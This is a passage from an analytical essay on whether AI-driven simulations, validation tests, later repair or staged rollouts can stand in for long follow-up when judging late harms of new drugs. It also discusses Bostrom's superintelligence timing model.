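Miller was extremely sceptical. He thought biology had no first principles comparable to the physical laws behind weather forecasts, and pointed out that the relevant processes last anywhere from femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) to decades. He also objected that nobody has the data to run trillions of experiments. The commenter correctly answered that the experiments would produce the data. Miller gave no calculation for his estimate that we have perhaps 0.01% of the data we would need.

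But a trillion tissue experiments that each last a month provide only a month of follow-up. They could teach researchers a great deal about how cells work, and a simulation would need that knowledge. The commenter also mentioned zebrafish genetically altered to develop cancer within two to four weeks. These fish are useful for studying cancer quickly, but a drug that takes ten years to cause a tumour in people might have no visible effect on a fish in a month.

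Another participant, whom Miller addresses as Dylan, agreed that slow real-world experiments might be necessary. He still expected the breakthroughs within a decade at most, which is just long enough for one round of ten-year follow-up.

### From atoms to a patient

The commenter suggested that an AI could simulate individual atoms and work up from there. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and ten years is about 3 × 10²³ femtoseconds. Updating every atom once per femtosecond would therefore take about 2 × 10⁵¹ updates for one patient. A computer doing a billion billion updates a second would need about 7 × 10²⁵ years.

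The commenter accepted that this takes far too much computation today and proposed simplified models for each scale, like those weather forecasters use. That is much more plausible, but it changes the argument, because the simulation would no longer follow from the laws of physics alone. Each simplification leaves something out, and the model's builders have to know that the omission will not matter after ten years.

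Simulating safety is easier in one respect than it sounds, because the simulation has to predict only how the hazard changes over time, not which patients will fall ill. Similarly, climate scientists can estimate average temperatures for a decade without forecasting any particular day's weather.

Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, "or even simulations", will reduce the number of rounds of trials, which he considers particularly important for drugs against ageing. This is more modest than the commenter's proposal. Fewer rounds would save many years even if the last version of the drug still needed long follow-up.

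Simulation has already replaced some testing in people. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a pacemaker designed to be safe in MRI scanners, which can overheat such devices and burn the heart. An ordinary trial would have needed thousands of participants to catch the few cases of overheating. The FDA accepted simulated evidence instead, and the pacemaker was on the market from 2011. But engineers understand the physics of this overheating well, and it happens during the scan, so the simulation replaced a large number of patients rather than a long wait.

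### Why short-term accuracy is not enough

The earlier proof about hazard curves also applies to simulations. If two simulations make the same predictions for the first two years after treatment and differ only later, any test against two-year records will give them the same score.

Small errors in a simulation can also compound. Suppose an error inflates the estimated size of a cluster of abnormal cells by a further 1% each month. After six months the estimate would be about 6% too high, which researchers might not notice. After ten years it would be about 3.3 times the true size.

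Some long-term predictions are reliable. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they have tested the laws of motion in many other ways and know which bodies affect the result. We could trust a biological simulation similarly if it included every process that matters. But a process with almost no effect in the first year is easy to leave out, and late harms often come from such processes.

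A simulation would also need to include what patients actually receive and what later happens to them. Even a perfect simulation of pure growth hormone would not have predicted CJD from contaminated glands. A simulation of Dengvaxia would have had to include later mosquito bites as well as the vaccine.

### What current models can predict

Biologists have begun by simulating single cells. Arc Institute, an American research organisation, asked teams in its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge to predict how gene activity in stem cells changes when researchers silence one gene. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. The organisers concluded in their *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that models built for this task did not yet consistently outperform other approaches.

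One competitor, the company Turbine, entered a simple regression model first described in 1970. According to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), the model led the leaderboard for a while before finishing 15th. A good overall score can also hide important mistakes. *VCBench* (2026), a set of tests for virtual cells, notes that simple models can match the general pattern of gene activity but still make substantial errors about which genes a change affects.

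Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task. Teams must predict how six cell lines respond when a gene is silenced, using models that were given no gene-silencing data from those lines. This is a good test of whether a model can handle unfamiliar cells, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict what happens to a person ten years later, because the cells are in a dish.

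Models of whole patients have made more progress. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthFormer, a model trained on data from more than 15,000 people, with up to 667 kinds of measurement, including blood tests, sleep and diet. The researchers then tested it on 200 people from a six-month nutrition trial that they had not used in training. For diastolic blood pressure, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match.

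Much of that accuracy depended on data collected from participants during the six months. Across the six measurements with the most data, the average correlation was 0.64 when the model received glucose readings, diet logs and clinic results collected during the trial, and 0.39 when it received only the measurements from the start. A regulator who wanted a prediction on the first day of treatment would have only those starting measurements.

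Lutsker and colleagues also compared HealthFormer with 41 published results from randomized trials, mostly of drugs and exercise. It predicted the right direction every time, and its estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 30 cases. Direction was a fairly easy test, because most or all of the effects were improvements, so a model that always predicted an improvement would have done about as well. The sizes are more informative:

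| Treatment and measurement | Predicted change | Change in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Empagliflozin, systolic blood pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Empagliflozin is a diabetes drug, so its effect on blood pressure is a side effect. HealthFormer got five side effects on blood pressure and weight wrong, and it overestimated all five. Late harms are usually side effects too, so these errors matter more for safety than the good result for ezetimibe. Lutsker and colleagues do not claim that the model can establish cause and effect, and their trial comparisons cover measurements such as cholesterol, not events such as heart attacks.

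Other models predict much further ahead, but they predict illness in general. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the records of 402,799 British people that can simulate up to 20 years of later diagnoses. When one person went on to develop a disease and a similar person did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the first person about 76% of the time, and 70% of the time when predicting ten years ahead.

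The researchers also simulated the later lives of people aged 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, and after 20 years fewer than 14% were. Simulations using only age and sex got 12% to 13% right, so the model had lost most of its advantage by then.

Delphi-2M could make 20-year predictions because its training records included other people who had already lived through those years. To test it on events after its training data ended, Shmatko and colleagues used diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022, one to two years later. A new drug has no earlier patients for a model to learn from. Delphi-2M also does not include drug use among its inputs, and its developers warn against interpreting its predictions as causal.

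Several other projects simulate patients. *EHR-MPC* (2026) forecasts how people with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might respond to different treatments. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 127,332 intensive-care patients and found that it forecast events about as well as models built for a single task. In *LifeLong Digital Twin*, Jiang, Yates and colleagues (2026) report that their method improved predictions of disease over five years.

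| Model | What it predicts | Time span | Simulates treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EHR-MPC* | The course of sepsis | For example, 24 hours | Yes |
| TWICE (Lyu and colleagues) | Events in intensive care | The stay in intensive care | Yes |
| HealthFormer (Lutsker and colleagues) | Body measurements | 6 months in the nutrition trial, about 2 years without a trial | Yes |
| LifeLong Digital Twin (Jiang and colleagues) | 25 disease outcomes | 5 years | Not in its reported tests |
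| Delphi-2M (Shmatko and colleagues) | More than 1,000 diseases | Up to 20 years | No |

None of these tests shows that a model can predict a new drug's harm ten years ahead. *Intervention-Conditioned Counterfactual Human Digital Twin Generator* (2026) proposes a model for long-term simulated treatment groups, and notes that earlier systems often focused on short-term outcomes or on generating records. The field is moving quickly, so the gap in the table could close, but showing convincingly that it had closed would take a different kind of test.

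### A test for long-range predictions

Researchers could test a model on older drugs whose late effects they already know. They would train the model without any evidence of those effects, freeze it so that nobody could adjust it after seeing the answers, and give it only what developers knew when each drug was approved. The model would then predict the extra risk of each illness for each year after treatment.

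Keeping the answers out of the AI's training data would be hard, because ordinary medical literature reports that DES causes cancer. Deleting the drug's name would not be enough, since papers on similar hormones could reveal the answer. Researchers might need to train the model only on material published before the first warning. They should also withhold whole families of drugs to test how well it handles a new mechanism.

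A test of a simulation model has to include harmless drugs that were followed for as long as the harmful ones, because a model that predicts serious late harm for every drug will never miss a harmful one. If researchers tested such a model on 200 drugs, 20 of which cause a serious late harm, it would catch all 20 but also wrongly flag the other 180.

| | Drugs with a late harm | Drugs without one |
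|---|---|---|
| Model predicts harm | 18 | 36 |
| Model predicts no harm | 2 | 144 |

This model catches 90% of the harmful drugs and raises a false alarm for 20% of the others. If only one new drug in 100 causes such a harm, then among 1,000 new drugs the model would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 198, so only about one warning in 23 would be right. Regulators who rejected every flagged drug would lose many good treatments. But the model would still be useful, because a drug it cleared would have about a 1 in 800 chance of causing the harm, down from 1 in 100.

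Even if the model caught all twenty harmful drugs, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. A reader commenting at Asimov Press, an online magazine, imagined an AI using simulations or lab-grown organs to get feedback 100 times faster than clinical trials, with 99% certainty that the results would carry over to people. To support that 99% figure for late harms, researchers would need to show that the AI caught about 300 known examples without a miss. There may not be that many well-documented late harms, and the ones on record are not all independent.

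If the model did well, researchers could register its predictions for new drugs in advance, giving the expected number of extra cases of each illness after one, two, five and ten years. The answers could not have leaked to the model, because nobody would know them yet. Poor predictions might show up within two years, but confirming the ten-year predictions would still take ten years.

AI could do the work on older drugs quickly, perhaps in days once the records were ready. A model that passed tests on many kinds of drug would be good evidence about another drug of a familiar kind, as a validated surrogate endpoint is. Regulators might then reasonably accept shorter follow-up before approval. The evidence would be weaker for a drug with a new mechanism. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, proposes letting validated models replace some trials.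 It also recommends testing models against the outcomes of real patients, "not merely against other models", and monitoring after approval.

### Repairing the harm later

Later repair could make the wait unnecessary even if no one can predict the harm. If a drug taken today causes a tumour in 15 years, but doctors can easily remove such a tumour by then, the patient may lose very little. This argument is strongest in a fast takeoff, because the AI systems that produced the drug would have 15 more years to develop the repair.

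The date a repair arrives matters a great deal because latency varies between patients. Suppose the median latency is 15 years, with the dispersion factor of 1.5 used earlier. Half of the patients would already be ill if the repair arrived in year 15, and about 16% if it arrived in year 10. Some of those patients who were already ill might still benefit, depending on how much of the damage remained reversible.

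Repair also has to work for each patient. If the four chances below are independent, the share of the harm that repair prevents is

share prevented = d × r × a × s

where d is the chance that doctors find the damage in time, r the chance that they can reverse it, a the chance that the patient can get the repair, and s the chance that the repair does not cause comparable harm itself. If each is 90%, repair prevents about 66% of the harm. If each is 70%, it prevents only 24%. Very good medicine might raise all four at once, so these figures only show how quickly modest doubts add up.

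The possibility of later repair gives no reason to stop watching patients, because finding the damage in time requires long follow-up. Treating a large population would help, since the first cases might appear years before most patients fell ill, and researchers could use those years to develop a repair. A repair that worked on many kinds of damage would need less warning. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested nanobots, microscopic robots that would remove cancer cells and repair the damage of ageing, possibly without anyone having to identify which drug caused the harm.

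Reversing damage is often harder than preventing it. Amodei is optimistic about preventing Alzheimer's disease but thinks existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. He expects some conditions caused by the brain's structure to be difficult too, though not impossible. New brain cells would not by themselves restore the memories the old ones held.

Patients also need access to treatment, and those most at risk may be the hardest to reach. Many women who use DMPA live where brain scans are scarce, so a better operation for meningioma would not help those whose tumours go undetected. Amodei identifies unequal access to new treatments as an important problem.

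Finally, the repair will itself be a new treatment. Miller could not imagine anyone using nanobots in patients without the first several thousand dying in "surprising and gruesome ways", though he gave no evidence for that number. The commenter suggested testing on living cancer tissue and on donated bodies. Those tests could reveal some immediate dangers, but not how a repair affects a living person ten years later.

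A repair may cause harm that itself needs repair, but this chain need not be endless. If each repair had a 10% chance of causing such harm, a patient would need about 0.11 further repairs on average after the first. At 50%, the average would be one. Doctors would not know the percentage when they began, though, because it depends on late effects that nobody has yet seen.

Amodei extends the argument by suggesting that people who lived to 150 might reach "escape velocity", with each advance keeping them alive long enough to benefit from the next, though he says there is no guarantee this is biologically possible. Longer lives would give doctors more time to find repairs, but they would also give late harms more time to appear. If a drug causes harm 40 years after it is taken, someone who takes it at 60 and dies at 85 will never experience that harm, but someone who lives to 150 probably will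 unless the repair comes first.

### Harms that repair fits poorly

This argument works well for a slow-growing tumour that shows on a scan, because doctors have time to act, but it doesn't work for sudden death. If the first sign of a damaged heart is a fatal rhythm disturbance, doctors would have to find and repair the damage before then. The commenter also proposed that new technology would repair and revive people soon after they died. That would cover almost any harm, but it assumes far more than a cure for a particular disease.

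Harm before birth is also difficult to repair because a drug may change how an organ forms. Doctors would then have to build something that never developed, rather than restore an earlier healthy state. Even a successful repair can come too late. If a woman whose mother took DES could not have children in her thirties, restoring her fertility at 70 would not give her back those years, and no later treatment could help a baby who had died after a premature birth.

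## When is it reasonable to treat people before late harms can be known?

Even when nobody can predict a late harm or count on repairing it, somebody has to start treatment before ten-year results exist, because those results can come only from people who started ten years earlier. Ten-year results would also leave year 20 unknown. The cancer that DES caused in daughters was most common at about age 19, so a rule against treating anyone while a late harm remained possible would give no clear point at which treatment could begin. Regulators do not apply such a rule. Under the E1 guideline, they ask for a year of data on drugs that people may take for decades.

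### Deaths from waiting and deaths from treating

Suppose a million people have a disease, and a new treatment will eventually kill 1% of those who take it. Treating them all now would cause 10,000 late deaths. Whether that is too many depends on how many deaths the treatment prevents in the meantime. If it prevents deaths in 2% of recipients a year, waiting ten years costs about 200,000 lives. If it prevents them in 0.01% a year, waiting costs about 1,000. (These figures ignore deaths from other causes and assume that the number of people at risk stays at a million.)

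| Recipients saved by the treatment each year | Lives lost by waiting ten years | Fatal late harm that would cancel out those lives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200,000 | 20% of recipients |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% of recipients |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1% of recipients |

The last column is the most useful when nobody knows how large the late harm will be. About 5% of French growth hormone recipients developed CJD. A fatal harm that common would outweigh ten years of benefit in the bottom two rows, but not in the top row. DES did not prevent miscarriages, so there was no benefit to justify any late harm.

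Waiting would not change the decision to use the most effective treatment. Even if doctors knew it would later kill 1% of patients, they should still use it, because it would save 20 times as many people within ten years. Knowing about the harm would help them monitor patients, but they could learn about it while treating people.

There may also be no late harm. If there is a one in ten chance that the treatment kills 1% of recipients, the expected number of late deaths falls from 10,000 to 1,000, and even the weakest treatment in the table is expected to do as much good as harm. Someone who thinks such harms are less likely than that should be willing to start sooner, and someone with a specific reason for suspicion, such as tumours in animals, should be more reluctant.

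### How many people should go first?

A fairly small group can reveal a harm that affects 1% of treated people. Suppose 1% of untreated people get an illness within ten years, and a treatment gives it to another 1%. If researchers follow 10,000 treated and 10,000 untreated people for ten years, they should see about 200 cases among the treated and 100 among the untreated. The standard error of the difference is about 17 cases, so a difference of 100 is nearly six standard errors and would almost never arise by chance.

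Suppose the harm takes at least ten years to appear, and the extra cases then occur evenly over the next decade. The table shows when researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the excess if everyone treated starts on the same day and the untreated group is the same size. The researchers compare only cases that occur after year ten, when the groups start to differ.

| People treated | Time until detection | Treated people who will eventually suffer the harm |
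|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.4 years | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 years | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10.0 years | 1,000,000 |

Treating 100,000 people instead of 10,000 brings the warning forward by about two years, which may well be worth it. Treating 100 million brings it forward by less than three more months and injures another 999,000 people. If those 100 million started treatment gradually over the decade instead of all on the first day, they would provide no earlier warning than the first group, which would reach year ten before them.

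The right size for the early group depends on the smallest harm that would change doctors' decisions. For the treatment that saves 2% of recipients a year, that is a harm to about 20% of recipients, and a few dozen people in each group would probably be enough to detect it. For the treatment that saves 0.1% a year, it is a harm to 1%, and detecting it takes about 2,400 people in each group. For the weakest treatment, it is a harm to 0.1%, and detecting it takes about 165,000 in each. A "modest" early group can therefore be quite large when the benefit is small, but even 165,000 people are far fewer than 100 million. Researchers have to follow a group of any size for as long as the harm might take to appear.

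### Expanding in stages

Developers can let more people start treatment as the first group's follow-up gets longer, rather than choosing between 10,000 patients and 100 million. The last column of the hypothetical schedule below gives the number of people who would eventually suffer a harm that affects 1% of patients, if it came to light during that stage and doctors then stopped treating new patients.

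| Years since the first patients started | Total treated | People who would suffer the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 to 5 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 to 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| After 10 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If all 100 million people started at once, a million would suffer the harm regardless of when researchers discovered it. Expanding treatment in stages protects people well against harms that appear in year one, three or seven, but not at all against a harm that appears only after the last expansion.

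However, under this schedule, patients would receive only about 0.5% of the treatment they could have had in the first ten years. If the treatment saved the lives of 0.1% of recipients a year, the delay would lead to about 995,000 deaths. It would protect at most 990,000 people from the late harm, so it would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain and fatal. If the treatment saved only 0.01% a year, the delay would lead to about 99,500 deaths, and the same schedule would make sense if the chance of the harm were more than about one in ten.

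Starting with the patients who have the most to gain would reduce the number of deaths caused by delay. Suppose that one million of the 100 million are severely ill, and that the treatment would save 2% of them a year but only 0.01% of the rest. Treating just the severely ill for the first ten years would prevent about 200,000 of the 299,000 deaths that treating everyone would prevent, while exposing only 1% as many people to the treatment. But severely ill patients can be a poor guide to late harm in healthier ones, so researchers would still need to include some healthier patients in the early group.

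Treating people in stages also protects them only if somebody acts on the early results. The Philippine dengue vaccination campaign went ahead in 2016, about two years after the first warning signs in the Dengvaxia trials.

#### Keeping a comparison group

Once a treatment is widely available, people in the untreated group will want it, and researchers may have no good argument for refusing. If it saves 2% of patients a year, keeping 10,000 people untreated for 12.4 years would lead to about 2,500 preventable deaths. If it saves 0.01% a year, there would be about 12. An untreated group is therefore easiest to justify for treatments with a small benefit.

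Even for a very effective treatment, researchers may not need to withhold it for the whole period. Suppose they choose at random who starts now and who starts 2.4 years later. If the harm takes at least ten years to appear, only the first group can have cases between years 10 and 12.4. The second group is therefore an untreated comparison for this harm, although everyone in it has been taking the drug for years. The warning would still come at 12.4 years, but the delay would lead to about 500 deaths instead of 2,500. If the manufacturer could not supply everyone at first, it could run a lottery for the early doses, and the delay would then cause no additional deaths.

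This method fails when a harm appears at a certain age or after a later trigger, because both groups reach that point together. If a drug injured girls' ovaries, women in both groups might discover it when they tried to have children at about 30. Researchers would then need people who never took the drug, and they are hard to recruit once access widens. Those who still refuse it may differ from everyone else in health or habits.

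### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient might die during surgery, but without it the risk of a fatal heart attack keeps accumulating. Likewise, launching superintelligence might kill everyone, but about 170,000 people already die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

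In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. His calculation counts only the interests of people alive today, and he says it does not by itself support any particular policy.

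In Bostrom's model, mortality falls on the day of launch, so he allows no time for developing, testing or distributing the medicine. Elsewhere he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because "many medical innovations must pass through extensive clinical trials" and then take time to spread around the world. He may expect superintelligence to avoid these delays, but he does not explain how it would find out what a rejuvenation treatment does ten years after it is given.

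Adding a delay changes his result only slightly. If death rates stayed at their present level for ten years after the launch, life expectancy would be about 1,100 years and the limit would fall from 97% to 96%. A late harm would change it much more. If the treatment's long-term effects raised the risk of death to 1% a year, life expectancy would be about 100 years and the limit would be 60%. The delay would matter most to people who are already very ill. At a constant death rate, someone with a life expectancy of two years has less than a 1% chance of surviving a ten-year delay.

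In Bostrom's later models, the risk of catastrophe can also fall as safety research advances. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait in the simplest of these models is about eight months. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalculated this case assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and got an optimal wait of 11 years.

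Several readers in that discussion objected to the surgery comparison. Jan Kulveit argued that it leaves out the patient's own preferences, as if a social planner decided when to operate. Many people care about more than how long they live, such as whether their children will be happy. Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. That is fair, but it doesn't answer another reader's point that a failed operation kills one patient, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone and prevent all future generations.

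Another reader questioned whether everyone would get the longer life. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the average lifespan of eight billion people would rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. Bostrom's threshold depends at least as much on wide access to the medicine as on how well it works.

### What carries over to a single treatment

Bostrom's basic point applies to any new drug, because patients who go without it are also at risk. The objection about killing bystanders is much weaker for a drug, because patients can refuse it and any harm would fall mostly on those who took it. Harm to a patient's future children is an important exception. Someone with a fatal illness and no other options could therefore reasonably accept a drug with unknown late effects, even if the same risk would be unacceptable for humanity as a whole.

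But some people can take a drug while others do not, so there is also less reason to risk treating everyone at once. In one of his more elaborate models, Bostrom replaces the fixed launch date with a policy of launching when safety tests go well and waiting when they go badly. Staged expansion is a policy of this kind. In Bostrom's model, a new test takes place whenever safety work has reduced the risk by another 20%, so faster research would bring the tests forward. But researchers can learn about a harm that appears in year ten only when the first patients reach that year.

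The possible gain from a single drug is usually also much smaller than 1,360 years of life. Let L₀ be the number of years someone will live without the treatment and L₁ the number with it if there is no late harm. Suppose the late harm would kill the patient exactly ten years after treatment, with probability q. Treatment then increases life expectancy if

q × (L₁ − 10) < L₁ − L₀

The left side is the expected loss from the late harm, and the right side is the gain from the treatment.

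| Patient | Years left without treatment | Years left with treatment and no late harm | Largest acceptable chance of death in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a fatal disease | 2 | 12 | Any chance |
| Adult with a chronic disease | 20 | 25 | 33% |
| Healthy adult | 40 | 41 | 3% |
| Healthy child | 75 | 76 | 1.5% |

The first patient should accept the treatment even if it is certain to kill them in year ten, because the disease would kill them eight years earlier. The healthy child gains only one year and could lose 66. The possibility of repairing the harm later would make somewhat more risk acceptable, but doctors can't know how much more.

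### Healthy people and children

The case for using a rejuvenation drug before its late harms are known is much weaker for healthy young people than for old people. Bostrom uses a death rate of about 0.07% a year for healthy 20-year-olds. Even a drug that prevented every death at that rate would save only about seven people in 1,000 over ten years, so a fatal late harm in 0.7% of users would cancel the benefit. A real drug would save fewer, since most deaths among people in their early twenties have external causes, such as accidents, that rejuvenation would not prevent. But if 5% of 80-year-olds die each year and the drug would prevent most of those deaths, waiting ten years could lead to hundreds of avoidable deaths per 1,000 people.

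The 20-year-olds also lose little by waiting. They will be only 30 when ten-year results arrive, and if the drug looks safe, they can still take it before they have aged much. Bostrom likewise accepts that young and healthy people can tolerate a longer delay than the old and sick. The first patients for an anti-ageing drug should therefore generally be older people who understand the uncertainty and have a lot to gain. The early group should also include a smaller number of younger volunteers to show whether the drug affects them differently.

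Children have more years ahead in which a late harm could appear, and a drug may disrupt organs that are still developing. They usually can't consent for themselves, so their parents and doctors accept the risk for them. These are good reasons to wait for results from adults when a child is healthy. But those results can't show what a drug does to a developing body, so some children will eventually have to be among the first of their age to take it.

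Some sick children cannot wait, however. A child who lacks growth hormone has to receive it while still growing, so a ten-year delay could remove most of the benefit. A girl with a life-threatening cancer may need chemotherapy within weeks. Her doctors can reasonably accept a risk to her ovaries to save her life, but they should tell her family about the risk, preserve her fertility if they can, and arrange follow-up into adulthood.
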